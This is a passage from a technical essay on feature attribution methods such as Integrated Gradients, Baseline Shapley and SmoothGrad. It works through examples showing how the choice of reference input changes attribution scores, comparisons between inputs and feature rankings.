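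Akhtar and Jalwana use a model with weights 4 and 1 in the region where both features exceed 1. They claim that the two scores always have a ratio of 4 when the reference is in that region. At x = (4, 4), this holds for their reference (3, 3), which gives scores of 4 and 1. But the reference (3.8, 2), which is in the same region, gives 0.8 and 2. So even within the region, the choice of reference changes the scores and can change which feature scores higher.

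The restriction also has drawbacks. If the user divides the scores, the result is the gradient, which they could have computed with one backward pass and no reference. The scores also don't reflect the model's behavior outside the region, and capturing that behavior was a main reason for integrating. For example, the courier's 8-kilogram parcel is in the region below the 10-kilogram threshold, and no reference in that region shows that the model uses weight.

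Linear regions of a large network are also hard to identify. Yang and colleagues approximate them by grouping training images with similar outputs and drawing references from the group that contains the explained image x. They argue that a large enough sample of these images will differ enough from x in its pixels to represent absent features. But images in different regions can produce similar outputs, so this method doesn't guarantee the equality with the gradient.

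Akhtar and Jalwana instead construct a reference for each image. They adjust a blurred copy until the network's outputs are close to those for the original, while keeping each pixel at least a set distance from its original value. Similar outputs again do not guarantee that the image and its reference lie in the same region. By completeness, full path scores sum to the difference in output, which is nearly zero here, so the positive and negative scores nearly cancel and no longer divide up the output.

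Even so, the constructed references do well on a common test of score maps, which compares the effect of inserting pixels in order of their scores with the effect of deleting them. On 2,500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, the method reaches 0.5311, while Integrated Gradients with a black image reaches 0.3711. The method reaches only 0.3809 when the black image replaces the constructed references, so nearly all of the gain comes from the choice of reference. This is good evidence that the reference affects the quality of a map, but the test does not measure whether the scores still depend on the reference.

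### When the reference is far away

Outside a shared linear region, the gradient still accounts for part of each score. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove this for every attribution method that satisfies completeness, linearity and the unused-feature rule, provided the model has continuous second derivatives. Write R for the error of the tangent at x, that is, the difference between the model and its linear approximation:

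R(z) = F(z) − F(x) − Σ_j ∂F/∂x_j(x) · (z_j − x_j)

The score of feature i is then

A_i(x, r) = (x_i − r_i) · ∂F/∂x_i(x) + (the score of feature i for the model R)

F is the sum of its tangent and the remainder R, so by linearity its scores are the sums of the scores of these two parts. The tangent is additive, so the axioms imply that each feature's score in it must be the slope times the change in that feature.

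In the parcel model, the difference between the model and its tangent at x is R(z) = (z1 − 2)(z2 − 3). For r = (0, 0), gradient times displacement gives 10 and 6, the scores are 7 and 3, and the remainder is −3 for each feature. For r = (1.9, 2.9), gradient times displacement gives 0.5 and 0.2, and the remainder is only −0.005 for each feature. Since R is zero at x, the remainders always sum to −R(r). However, this sum can be small even when the individual remainders are large, because remainders of opposite sign can cancel.

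The remainder is large when the model curves strongly or the reference is far from x. For Integrated Gradients, a direct bound follows from the formula for the average slope. If M is the largest curvature along the line (the operator norm of the matrix of second derivatives), the remainder for feature i is at most

M · |x_i − r_i| · ‖x − r‖ / 2

Halving the displacement halves the gradient term but quarters this bound.

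Taimeskhanov and Garreau give a more general bound of L·d·M/2 for models with d features between 0 and 1, where M is now the largest curvature anywhere in that range. The bound requires that if two models' outputs never differ by more than ε, their scores differ by at most L·ε. Baseline Shapley meets this condition because its scores are averages of differences between outputs, but Integrated Gradients does not. For example, the outputs of the model sin(n·(x1 − x2))/√n shrink towards zero as n grows, but for x = (1, 1) and r = (0, 0) its Integrated Gradients scores are √n and −√n, which grow without limit. This counterexample is not from their paper. They present the result as covering all methods that satisfy the axioms and the condition, and they name Integrated Gradients among the methods that behave like gradient times input.

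They also suggest extending the bound to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks and then gradually reducing the smoothing. But as the smoothing shrinks, the second derivative near each kink grows, so M grows without limit and the bound becomes useless. The decomposition is sound, but the conclusion that all such methods are close to gradient times input holds only where the remainder is small. In the parcel model with the reference (0, 0), the remainder is as large as the whole score for postage.

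### Sensitivities in the Lorenz-63 study

Higgs and colleagues made two Integrated Gradients maps of the Lorenz-63 forecasting network and also mapped its gradients, which require no reference input. The gradients are small on both lobes and largest in the region between them, where a slight disturbance can send the system to the other lobe. In that region, y matters most, followed by x, and z matters little.

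In the Integrated Gradients map for the mean state, by contrast, all three variables have low scores around the centre of the two-lobed shape, close to where the gradients peak. A user who read low scores as low sensitivity would conclude that the forecast is most stable in this region, when it is actually most sensitive there.

Because the system's equations are known, the study could compare each method with a counterpart computed from the physics alone. For the gradient, this is the exact derivative of the true forecast. For Integrated Gradients, it is the same derivative integrated along the line from the reference. Over 500 sampled states, the sizes of the values from each method correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with those of the matching counterpart, excluding one LRP rule, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with those of a mismatched one. Sign agreement showed a smaller gap, at 0.90 to 1.00 for matching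 pairs and 0.65 to 0.76 for mismatched ones. Sensitivities and scores are therefore different quantities in this system, and neither is a noisy estimate of the other.

The gradients agreed least with the physics on the lobes, where the network forecasts best. Even without a reference input, a gradient describes only the network, which may have learned the wrong slopes.

Higgs and colleagues also computed an intermediate map, using SHAP values with references drawn from real states within a fixed radius of each explained state, and it resembled the gradient map. The limit derived above explains only part of this resemblance. For nearby references, the average score is roughly the partial derivative times the difference between x_i and the average reference value, so it also depends on where x sits among its neighbours. If the neighbours surround x evenly, the first-order terms cancel.

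### A neighbourhood in place of a reference

The analyst chooses the radius in that calculation, and other methods that avoid a reference require a similar choice. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of x with random noise added, usually to produce a cleaner map, and the analyst has to set the noise's standard deviation, σ. In the parcel model, the average gradient is (5, 2) whatever the value of σ, because the partial derivatives are linear and the noise averages out.

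In the courier model, SmoothGrad's result depends on σ, the standard deviation of the noise. The slope is 0 below 10 kilograms and 1 above, so for a parcel of 8 kilograms SmoothGrad returns the probability that the noise raises the weight above 10 kilograms. That probability is 0.02 for σ = 1, 0.16 for σ = 2 and 0.31 for σ = 4, while the gradient is 0.

LIME fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the outputs at sampled points, giving more weight to points near x. The user must choose how quickly the weight falls with distance. If the weighted points follow the same normal distribution as SmoothGrad's noise, the slopes of a least-squares line fitted to the courier's charges converge to the slopes just listed as the number of points grows. This follows from Stein's lemma, a standard identity for the normal distribution.

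SmoothGrad can also be applied to methods other than the gradient, and the result keeps any reference those methods have. Kindermans and colleagues found that gradient times input failed their constant-shift test with or without smoothing, so anyone using the smoothed version has to justify both the noise width and the implicit zero reference.

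## Does the reference cancel when two inputs are compared?

The gradient does not depend on a reference input, but it describes the model only near one point. Analysts often want to explain why two inputs that are further apart have different outputs. One method is to explain both inputs against the same reference and subtract one set of scores from the other. If the attribution method is complete, the scores for inputs x and y sum to F(x) − F(r) and F(y) − F(r), where F is the model's output and r is the reference. F(r) therefore cancels when the totals are subtracted, but the reference does not necessarily cancel when each feature's scores are subtracted.

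In a linear model, the reference cancels because b_i·(x_i − r_i) − b_i·(y_i − r_i) = b_i·(x_i − y_i). Researchers also subtract explanations of nonlinear models. *High-Dimensional Online Change Point Detection with Adaptive Thresholding and Interpretability* (2026) tries to detect when a data stream changes and which features are responsible. To compare its own feature scores with those of Integrated Gradients and two other attribution methods, it takes the absolute difference between the attributions for two samples of data.

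The parcel model shows what can go wrong. The firm's bill was 10 in month x = (2, 3) and 7 in month y = (1, 5), when it posted one parcel at a postage of 5. The shared-reference difference between the two months for feature i is A_i(x, r) − A_i(y, r). The values below, like the other calculations for this model, follow from the definitions and do not come from a publication.

| Reference r | Scores at x | Scores at y | Shared-reference differences | Sum of differences |
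|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 7 and 3 | 4.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 and 0.5 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 4 and 3 | 0 and 4 | 4 and −1 | 3 |
| (3, 0) | −3.5 and 7.5 | −9 and 10 | 5.5 and −2.5 | 3 |
| (0, 7) | 14 and −4 | 8 and −1 | 6 and −3 | 3 |

Only the sum of the two differences is fixed, at F(x) − F(y) = 3. For a general reference r = (r1, r2), the difference is 2.5 + r1 + r2/2 for the number of parcels and 0.5 − r1 − r2/2 for the postage, so changing r can move credit from one feature to the other. The sum of the absolute differences also depends on r, and is 3 for r = (0, 0) and 8 for r = (3, 0).

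### A detour through the reference

Integrated Gradients uses the same straight line in both directions, so the score for going from y to r is the negative of the score for going from r to y. The shared-reference difference is therefore the score for the path from y to r and then to x. With r = (0, 0), the bill falls from 7 to 0 and then rises to 10 along this path.

Sun and Sundararajan considered explaining a change this way, with zero as the shared reference, but rejected it because it does not reflect how the function behaves between the two inputs. They also note that it violates affine scale invariance and the local version of the unused-feature rule.

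The parcel model shows both violations. If the firm records each month as a change from (1, 1), the zero vector stands for (1, 1) instead of an empty month, and the differences change from 2.5 and 0.5 to 4 and −1. For the local rule, compare x with a month of two parcels at a postage of 5, which costs 14. The number of parcels is the same in both months, so it cannot have contributed to the gap of −4. With r = (0, 0), however, the scores for the more expensive month are 9 and 5, and the shared-reference differences are −2 and −2, which attributes half of the gap to the number of parcels.

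The difference can also have the wrong sign. Postage fell from 5 to 3 between y and x, which can only lower the bill, yet the difference in its attribution for r = (0, 0) is +0.5. Postage falls by 5 on the path from y to the empty month, while the firm posts half a parcel on average, which contributes −2.5. It then rises by 3 on the path from the empty month to x, while the firm posts one parcel on average, which contributes +3.

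Conditional Nonnegativity gives a simple way to avoid this error. Suppose F never decreases in feature i, and r_i lies between y_i and x_i. If x_i is larger than y_i, then A_i(x, r) cannot be negative and A_i(y, r) cannot be positive, so the difference A_i(x, r) − A_i(y, r) cannot be negative. If x_i is smaller, the difference cannot be positive. This holds for any reference values of the other features, as long as F is non-decreasing in feature i over the range the two comparisons cover. In the parcel model, any reference with a postage between 3 and 5 and a non-negative number of parcels gives postage a difference of −1 or less.

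An analyst may still want to compare two inputs through a reference. If r = (1, 1) is the firm's budget, A_i(x, r) and A_i(y, r) explain how far each month overshot it, and their difference describes how that explanation changed. The analyst is then asking about the budget and has no reason to want it to cancel.

### The scores around a triangle

The trip through r is one route from y to x. The straight line is another, and it gives the direct comparison, the scores A_i(x, y) that result from using y itself as the reference for x. In the parcel model these are

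A_1(x, y) = (2 − 1) · (2 + (3 + 5)/2) = 6

A_2(x, y) = (3 − 5) · (2 + 1)/2 = −3

The two routes form a triangle with corners x, y and r. The reference cancels only if both routes give feature i the same score.

Cheng (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking*, has a name for the discrepancy. The paper studies systems that rank items by a score F, and it uses Integrated Gradients along the line between two items to divide the gap in their scores among the features. For three items, it adds up one feature's scores around the triangle and calls the total the triangle curl. With the reference as the third item, the triangle curl of feature i is

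κ_i = A_i(x, y) + A_i(y, r) + A_i(r, x)

Since A_i(r, x) = −A_i(x, r), rearranging gives

A_i(x, r) − A_i(y, r) = A_i(x, y) − κ_i

So the shared-reference difference is the direct comparison minus the triangle curl. For r = (0, 0), the curl is 6 + 4.5 − 7 = 3.5 for the number of parcels and −3 + 2.5 − 3 = −3.5 for the postage. Cheng points out that the curls of all the features must sum to zero, because the output returns to its starting value after a full circuit.

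A single feature's curl need not be zero because its score is a line integral of only one component of the gradient, ∂F/∂x_i. Around a closed loop, the integrals of all the components sum to zero, but each one can be nonzero.

Consider a small rectangle with width h in x1 and height k in x2, and go around it clockwise. Feature 1 changes only along the top, where it increases by h, and along the bottom, where it decreases by h. Its score for the circuit is therefore about

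h · [∂F/∂x1 at the top − ∂F/∂x1 at the bottom] ≈ h · k · ∂²F/∂x1∂x2

which is the rectangle's area times the mixed second derivative. The mixed derivative measures how the effect of one feature changes with the value of the other. It is 1 in the parcel model, because each extra dollar of postage raises the cost of one more parcel by a dollar.

Now fill the triangle with such rectangles and go around each of them clockwise. Neighbouring rectangles share a side, which the two circuits cross in opposite directions, so the contributions of the inner sides cancel. Only the outer boundary remains. In the limit of ever smaller rectangles, this is Stokes' theorem in the plane:

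κ_1 = ± ∬ ∂²F/∂x1∂x2 dx1 dx2

where the integral runs over the triangle. The sign is plus if the circuit from r to y to x and back to r is clockwise, and minus otherwise. Feature 2 has the opposite sign. Sun and Sundararajan and Ward and colleagues use the same theorem to compare paths from a reference to an input, and here it compares two routes from one input to another.

For r = (0, 0), the triangle's area is ½ · |2·5 − 3·1| = 3.5. The mixed derivative is 1 and the circuit is clockwise, so κ_1 = 3.5, and the shared-reference difference is 6 − 3.5 = 2.5, as in the table. For r = (1, 1), the area is 2, so the difference is 6 − 2 = 4. For r = (3, 0), the area is 0.5, so the difference is 6 − 0.5 = 5.5.

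An example from Lundstrom and colleagues provides an independent check of the formula. For the model x1·x2, the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each feature a score of 0.5. If the path first circles the unit square n times clockwise, the scores become 0.5 + n for feature 1 and 0.5 − n for feature 2. Each circuit encloses an area of 1 and moves one unit of credit from feature 2 to feature 1, as the formula predicts.

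In the last row of the table, the reference (0, 7) lies on the straight line through x and y, so the triangle is flat and the curl is zero. For Integrated Gradients, every reference on that line gives the same shared-reference differences, which equal the scores of the direct comparison. This holds for any model, provided the integrals exist, because the detour only goes back and forth along that line.

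### The exact condition for smooth models

A reference-free difference for every pair of inputs requires much more than a fortunate choice of r. Let F have continuous second derivatives on an open box. Under Integrated Gradients, feature i's shared-reference difference is the same for every reference and for all pairs of inputs in the box if and only if

∂²F/∂x_i∂x_j = 0 everywhere in the box, for every other feature j

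In other words, feature i must not interact with any other feature.

One direction of the proof assumes that all these mixed derivatives are zero. Then ∂F/∂x_i depends only on x_i, so it is the derivative of some function f_i(x_i). Therefore A_i(x, r) = f_i(x_i) − f_i(r_i), and subtracting A_i(y, r) leaves f_i(x_i) − f_i(y_i).

Conversely, suppose that the difference never depends on the reference r. When r = y, the difference is A_i(x, y), because A_i(y, y) is zero. It must therefore equal A_i(x, y) for every r, so κ_i is zero for every triangle in the box. If the mixed derivative for features i and j were non-zero at some point, by continuity it would keep the same sign in a small neighbourhood. Its integral over a small triangle there in which only features i and j vary would then be non-zero, so κ_i would be non-zero for that triangle, which is a contradiction.

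This result is closely related to a theorem by Cheng that covers all paths, not only the sides of triangles. According to the theorem, feature i's score depends only on the path's endpoints if and only if the same mixed derivatives are zero. If they are zero for every feature, the model is additive, but a single feature can meet the condition in a model that is not additive. Suppose the courier adds a collection fee, x3, to the parcel bill, so that F = 2·x1 + x1·x2 + x3. The shared-reference difference for the fee is x3 − y3 for every reference, although the differences for the parcels and the postage still depend on r.

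The condition has to cover all pairs, because the reference can cancel for a particular pair by coincidence. In the model x1·(x2 − x3), suppose two inputs have the same values of x1 and x2 − x3. Feature 1 then has the same score at both inputs for any reference, so the difference between its scores is always zero, even though it interacts with both other features.

Baseline Shapley obeys the same condition on a box, and the proof, which again does not come from a publication, needs no derivatives. Take two inputs x and y that differ only in feature j, and a reference r that differs from x only in feature i. Writing out the Shapley formula with the values of features i and j shown and all others held fixed gives

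A_i(x, r) − A_i(y, r) = ½ · { [F(x_i, x_j) − F(r_i, x_j)] − [F(x_i, y_j) − F(r_i, y_j)] }

The braces contain the effect of switching feature i when feature j is at x_j, minus its effect when feature j is at y_j. The shared-reference difference is zero when r = x. If that difference does not depend on the reference, the expression in braces must therefore be zero for every choice of values, so the effect of feature i never depends on feature j. This argument uses only outputs, so it also covers decision trees. Ward and colleagues note that Stokes' theorem does not apply to discontinuous functions, which include decision trees.

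### How large the gap can be

Few trained models meet the exact condition, so the size of the triangle curl matters in practice. With more than two features, Cheng's version of Stokes' theorem gives κ_i as a sum over the other features j. Each term integrates the mixed derivative over the triangle's projection onto the plane of features i and j. Two triangles with the same area can have different projections, so κ_i depends on the direction in which the inputs differ as well as the distance between them.

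A bound follows directly. Let M_ij be the largest absolute value of ∂²F/∂x_i∂x_j on the triangle, and let a_ij be the area of the projection:

a_ij = ½ · |(x_i − r_i)(y_j − r_j) − (x_j − r_j)(y_i − r_i)|

Then, for Integrated Gradients,

|κ_i| ≤ Σ_j M_ij · a_ij

where the sum runs over all features other than i. The shared-reference difference for feature i is within this distance of the direct comparison, and the differences for two references can be no further apart than the sum of their bounds. In the parcel model, where the mixed derivative is constant, the bound is exact. The areas need only the three inputs, but M_ij requires knowledge of the model's curvature throughout the triangle, which is hard to obtain for a large network.

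The reference still matters when x and y are close together. The triangle is then thin, but its area shrinks only in proportion to the distance between x and y, and so do the scores of the direct comparison. For example, the month (1.9, 3.2) is a tenth of the way from x to y and has a bill of 9.88. The direct comparison gives 0.51 and −0.39. The shared-reference differences are 0.16 and −0.04 for r = (0, 0), and 0.46 and −0.34 for r = (3, 0), so the parcel score still changes almost threefold with the reference. The reference matters less when it is also close to both inputs, because shrinking the whole triangle by a factor of ten divides its area by a hundred and the scores of the direct comparison by roughly ten.

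### Networks with kinks

ReLU networks are linear within each region, so their mixed second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and their interactions occur at the kinks between regions. Checking the condition at randomly chosen points would therefore find no violation, even if the reference does not cancel. The proof for smooth models does not apply here because it assumes continuous second derivatives.

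The function min(x1, x2) is a small example. It could represent the output of a process that needs equal amounts of two ingredients, and a network can compute it with one ReLU in addition to a linear term:

min(x1, x2) = x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2)

At x = (0.9, 1), the first ingredient is scarcer than the second, and the output is 0.9. At y = (1.1, 1), the second is scarcer, and the output is 1. So F(x) − F(y) = −0.1.

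With r = (0, 0), the first ingredient is scarcer along the straight line to x, so feature 1 gets the whole score of 0.9. The second ingredient is scarcer along the line to y, so feature 1 gets 0 there. Feature 1's shared-reference difference is therefore 0.9, nine times the size of the change in output, and feature 2's difference of −1 almost offsets it. With r = (0, 1), the second ingredient never changes. Feature 1 scores 0.9 at x and 1 at y, where the output stops rising once x1 passes 1, so its difference is −0.1. Changing the reference changes both the sign and the size of feature 1's difference, although the two inputs are only 0.2 apart.

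The triangle formula still accounts for the gap once it includes the kink. For r = (0, 0), the triangle has an area of only 0.1, but the kink runs through it from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and ∂F/∂x1 changes by 1 across the kink. The kink's contribution to the curl is the size of this jump times the kink's length inside the triangle, measured along the x1 axis, so it is 1 · 1 = 1. This equals the gap between 0.9 and the direct comparison's score of −0.1. The bound from the previous subsection gives no useful number here, because smoothing the kink causes the same problem as in Taimeskhanov and Garreau's bound.

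Some kinks create no interaction between features. The courier's charge for each kilogram above 10 has a kink, but it depends on weight alone, so the reference still cancels. A ReLU whose input combines two or more features has an oblique kink, which can stop the reference from cancelling. If x, y and r all lie in one linear region, the triangle contains no kink and the shared-reference difference is w_i·(x_i − y_i).

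### Direct comparison

The direct comparison uses no third input. In the parcel model, its score of 6 comes from posting one more parcel, at an average postage of 4 dollars plus 2 for handling, and its score of −3 comes from paying 2 dollars less postage per parcel on an average of 1.5 parcels. Unlike the shared-reference differences, these scores depend only on how the model behaves between the two months' inputs.

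If the two inputs differ in a single feature, the direct comparison has only one possible result. Sundararajan and colleagues note that completeness then requires attributing the whole change to that feature. For the months (2, 3) and (2, 5), the direct comparison attributes the full −4 to postage, whereas the shared-reference differences for r = (0, 0) split it evenly.

Comparing two inputs without a third is especially useful when no sensible third input exists. *Explaining the "Why"* describes a computer service that handled 70 requests in one minute, 50 of them successfully, and 150 in the next, 100 of them successfully. The success rate fell from 71.4% to 66.7%. If the shared reference were zero successes and zero requests, its success rate would be 0/0, which is undefined. The paper instead divides up the change from the first minute to the second directly, with algorithms based on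 the Shapley value or on Integrated Gradients' counterpart in game theory.

However, the scores still depend on the path chosen between y and x. In the parcel model, changing the number of parcels first gives scores of 7 and −4, changing the postage first gives 5 and −2, and the straight line gives 6 and −3. All three pairs sum to 3. Cheng gives the general formulas for these three paths when the model is a product of two features.

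The success rate shows how much the path can matter. Using only the totals, Baseline Shapley attributes 52.4 percentage points to the successes and −57.1 to the requests, while Integrated Gradients attributes 47.6 and −52.4. The methods differ on each input by about as much as the entire 4.8-point drop in the rate. Baseline Shapley also evaluates a minute with 100 successes among 70 requests, a success rate of 143%, whereas every point on Integrated Gradients' straight-line path has fewer successes than requests. These figures follow from the two formulas and do not appear in the paper.

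When x and y are compared, either can be the reference. With Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley, swapping them only reverses the signs of the attributions, so the choice is harmless. Serial cost sharing follows a different path in each direction, so swapping them can also change the sizes of the attributions. It gives 6.5 and −3.5 going from y to x, but −5.5 and 2.5 going from x to y.

Cheng recommends explaining the gap between two items as a single function, G(u, v) = F(u) − F(v), because explaining F(x) and F(y) separately can introduce baseline choices unrelated to the comparison. Using G does not by itself remove the reference. G has twice as many features as F, and Integrated Gradients needs a starting value for each of them. Any point (z, z) is a plausible start, because G is zero there. Starting from (r, r), the scores for feature i in u and in v are A_i(x, r) and −A_i(y, r),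 which add up to the shared-reference difference again. Starting from (y, y) gives the direct comparison, which has no third input because the path starts at y. An analyst can get the same result by explaining F with y as the reference.

A direct comparison can also use a constructed input. For medical models, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) sets the Integrated Gradients reference to a counterfactual, an altered version of the patient's data to which the model responds differently. It argues against presenting the altered pixels themselves as the explanation, because they show what changed but not which changes influenced the output. In its example images, the maps of altered pixels highlight many areas outside the region of interest. The images alone are weak evidence, since a model may well use pixels that a doctor would ignore. The argument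 is sound in principle, because a pixel that the model never uses can differ between the two images but always scores zero under Integrated Gradients.

Direct comparisons have the drawback that they do not add up across more than two inputs. Suppose the firm's last three months were (1, 1), (1, 5) and (2, 3). Comparing the second month with the first gives credits of 0 and 4, and comparing the third with the second gives 6 and −3, for a total of 6 and 1. Comparing the third month directly with the first gives 4 and 3. Both pairs sum to the rise of 7 in the bill, but the credit for the number of parcels differs by 2, which is the triangle curl for these three months.

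Differences between scores that share a reference do add up in this way, because the middle month's scores cancel. An analyst who tracks a model over many months must therefore accept either scores that depend on a chosen reference or inconsistent comparisons. Cheng proves that a set of pairwise numbers is consistent around every cycle exactly when each number is the difference between two scores, one for each item. For Integrated Gradients on a smooth model, a feature's direct comparisons meet this requirement for all inputs only if that feature does not interact with any other. The reference cancels under the same condition.

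## Does the order of the features survive a change of reference?

An analyst may care only about which feature comes first, not about the scores. A change of reference that altered every score but left the features in the same order would then do no harm. But an analyst can rank either features or inputs. Ranking the features within a single explanation means comparing A_1(x, r) with A_2(x, r), while ranking inputs by one feature's score means comparing A_1(x, r) with A_1(y, r). A bank needs the first kind of ranking to tell an applicant the main reason for a refusal, and the second to find the applicants whose debts counted most against them.

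A change of reference affects the two orders very differently. The results and numbers below follow from the definitions unless a source is named.

### A linear model already changes the order

The order of the features can change with the reference. For F = x1 + x2 at x = (3, 2), the reference r = (0, 0) gives scores of 3 and 2, so feature 1 comes first. With r = (2, 0), the scores are 1 and 2, so feature 2 comes first. Ranking by absolute value gives the same reversal, since all the scores are positive.

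Using another attribution method would not help. Sun and Sundararajan's result for additive models implies that every path method and Baseline Shapley give a linear model the same scores, b_i·(x_i − r_i). Requiring every reference to have the same output would not help either. The references (0, 0) and (2, −2) both have an output of 0, but the second gives scores of 1 and 4.

In a linear model whose slopes are all non-zero, the choice of reference can in fact produce any scores at all. To give feature i the score s_i, set

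r_i = x_i − s_i/b_i

Changing the reference can therefore produce any of the n! orders of the features for the same model and input. Readers cannot infer anything about the slopes from a ranking reported without its reference.

### The half-space of references that keeps a pair in order

For a given pair of features, the references that keep one ahead of the other have a simple shape. In a linear model, feature i scores at least as high as feature j when b_i·(x_i − r_i) ≥ b_j·(x_j − r_j). Moving the reference values to one side gives

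b_i·r_i − b_j·r_j ≤ b_i·x_i − b_j·x_j

This is a linear inequality in r, so its solutions form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. In the example, the condition is r1 − r2 ≤ 1, which holds at (0, 0) but not at (2, 0).

The boundary always passes through x, where every score is zero. Reflecting the reference through x, from r to 2x − r, changes the sign of every score and so reverses the ranking. In the example, moving the reference from (0, 0) to (6, 4) changes the scores from 3 and 2 to −3 and −2.

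The inequality also shows how secure an order is. The shortest move of the reference that produces a tie has length

(A_i − A_j) / √(b_i² + b_j²)

which is 1/√2, or about 0.71, for the reference (0, 0). If the analyst can only say that each reference value lies in some range, one corner of that range settles the matter. Suppose both values lie between 0 and 0.9. The largest possible r1 − r2 is 0.9, at the corner (0.9, 0), so feature 1 leads for every reference in the range. If the range extends to 2, it does not. With more features, each pair has its own half-space, and the references that preserve the whole ranking lie where all of them overlap.

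Interactions usually bend the boundary, but in the parcel model, F = 2·x1 + x1·x2 at (2, 3), it stays flat. Subtracting the two scores gives

A_1 − A_2 = 5·(2 − r1) − 2·(3 − r2)

The numbers 5 and 2 are the components of the local gradient. The product term adds the same remainder to both scores, so it cancels in the difference. The number of parcels outranks the postage whenever r1 is below 0.8 + 0.4·r2. The references (0, 0) and (1, 1) satisfy this condition and (3, 0) does not, which matches the scores in the first table.

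No order of features i and j holds for all references if the model F has continuous partial derivatives around x and those with respect to i and j, written g_i and g_j, are not both zero at x. F is approximately linear near x, and references arbitrarily close to x produce both orders. Let r = x − s·v for a direction v and a small distance s. Under Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley, A_i/s tends to g_i·v_i as s shrinks. Since g_i and g_j are not both zero, some v makes g_i·v_i larger than g_j·v_j, and feature i then ranks above feature j once s is small enough. The opposite direction, −v, ranks feature j above feature i.

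The argument applies only if a feature's reference value can be either above or below its input value. If a pixel is at full brightness, its reference value cannot be higher, so an order of the features may hold for all permitted references.

If both derivatives are zero, an order can hold for every reference and still be misleading. In the earlier example, a building's energy use is (x1 − 20)², where x1 is the outdoor temperature. At 20 degrees, the temperature's score is −(r1 − 20)², which is never positive, so the only feature the model uses never ranks above an unused one.

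### Symmetric features and models of a sum

Restricting the references can keep features in the same order. In the simplest case, two features stay tied. If features i and j are interchangeable and x_i = x_j, the symmetry axiom implies that they have equal scores for every reference with r_i = r_j.

A second case covers models that depend only on the sum of the features, F = G(x1 + … + xn), explained against a reference with the same value c in every feature. All the partial derivatives are then equal, so Integrated Gradients gives

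A_i(x, r) = m · (x_i − c)

where m is the average slope of G between the two sums:

m = [F(x) − F(r)] / [(x1 + … + xn) − n·c]

If the sums are equal, m is the slope of G at that sum. The scores of features i and j differ by m·(x_i − x_j), so the method ranks the features by their values when m is positive and in reverse when m is negative. If G always increases, m is positive for every c, so the order is the same for all references of this kind.

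Without that condition, the order can change even within this narrow class. One example is F = (x1 + x2 − 4)² at (3, 2), where the output is 1.

| Reference r | F(r) | Average slope m | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 16 | −3 | −9 | −6 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Baseline Shapley preserves the order by value in a wider set of models. The difference between two of its scores is a weighted average, with positive weights, of

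v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})

over the sets S that contain neither feature. The first term has feature i at x_i and feature j at r_j, and the second has feature i at r_i and feature j at x_j. Suppose that F is symmetric in the two features, that it never decreases in either, and that r_i = r_j. By symmetry, the comparison is then between one feature at x_i and the same feature at x_j, with everything else equal. The larger value can't produce the lower output, so the feature with the larger value never scores lower.

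Integrated Gradients lacks this property. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of min(x1, x2) at (5, 1) with reference (0, 0). The function is symmetric and never decreases when either feature increases, yet Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to feature 2, which has the smaller value. They report Baseline Shapley's scores as 2.5 and −1.5, but their own definition gives 0.5 and 0.5, because switching either feature alone leaves the minimum at 0 and then switching the other raises it to 1. The printed −1.5 would also break Conditional Nonnegativity, because raising feature 2 never lowers the minimum. The scores from their definition therefore don't support their reading that feature 2 is "trying to decrease" the minimum.

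### What the axioms say about order

Few of the standard axioms concern the order of the features. Of the axioms that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use to single out Integrated Gradients, three compare one feature's score with another's.

Symmetry can establish only that features tie in the order. Proportionality applies when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is the zero vector. It requires each attribution A_i to equal k·x_i for some constant k. Since k may be negative, the axiom determines the order only up to reversal. Proportionality admittedly seems more natural for investors who put dollars into a common fund than for the inputs of a machine-learning model.

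Symmetric monotonicity reaches further, but it orders the scores per unit of displacement, not the scores themselves. If the partial derivative for feature i is no larger than that for feature j throughout the box between r and x, it requires

A_i(x, r) / (x_i − r_i) ≤ A_j(x, r) / (x_j − r_j)

whenever neither denominator is zero. (The full axiom also compares features across two models.) These divided scores are the average slopes from the discussion of local gradients. Their order is much more stable than that of the scores. In a linear model they equal the slopes b_i for every reference. In the parcel model, the divided score for the number of parcels is the larger one unless r1 exceeds 5 + r2. That covers (3, 0), where the undivided scores change places, but not (6, 0), where the divided scores are 3.5 and 4.

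Baseline Shapley does not guarantee this. The two partial derivatives of (x1 + x2)³ are equal to each other at every point, so the axiom requires the two features to have equal scores once each score is divided by that feature's change from the reference. At (5, 1) with reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives 180/5 = 36 and 36/1 = 36, while Baseline Shapley gives 170/5 = 34 and 46/1 = 46.

Another of their characterisations starts from single products such as (x1 − r1)¹⁰⁰·(x2 − r2). When both features move by 2 from the reference, the output is 2¹⁰¹. Integrated Gradients divides this output in the ratio of the exponents, 100 to 1, and the Shapley formula divides it equally. The exponents determine the order here for any r, but only because the model itself contains r. For a fixed model, changing the reference changes the products in its expansion.

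### Demand monotonicity

Changing the reference does not reorder inputs ranked by a single feature's score if that feature does not interact with others, because the change shifts the score by the same amount for every input.

When features interact, a weaker guarantee comes from the economics of cost sharing, in which several agents each demand some quantity of a good and have to divide the joint cost. An agent who demands more should not pay less. Friedman and Moulin call this demand monotonicity in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*. For attribution, it applies to two inputs x and y that differ only in feature i and share a reference r. If F never decreases in feature i and y_i is larger than x_i, then A_i(y, r) must be at least A_i(x, r).

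Sundararajan and Najmi list demand monotonicity among the properties of Baseline Shapley, and the formula confirms it for every reference. Each term in the sum for feature i is the change in output when feature i switches from its reference value. The output before the switch doesn't involve x_i or y_i, so it is the same for both inputs and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. This leaves

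A_i(y, r) − A_i(x, r) = Σ_S w_S · [ F(y_i; S) − F(x_i; S) ]

where w_S is the weight in the Shapley formula and F(y_i; S) is the output with feature i at y_i, the features in S at their actual values and the rest at their reference values. No bracket is negative if F never decreases in feature i, and the weights are positive. The argument needs no derivatives, so it covers decision trees, and it works whether r_i lies above or below the two values.

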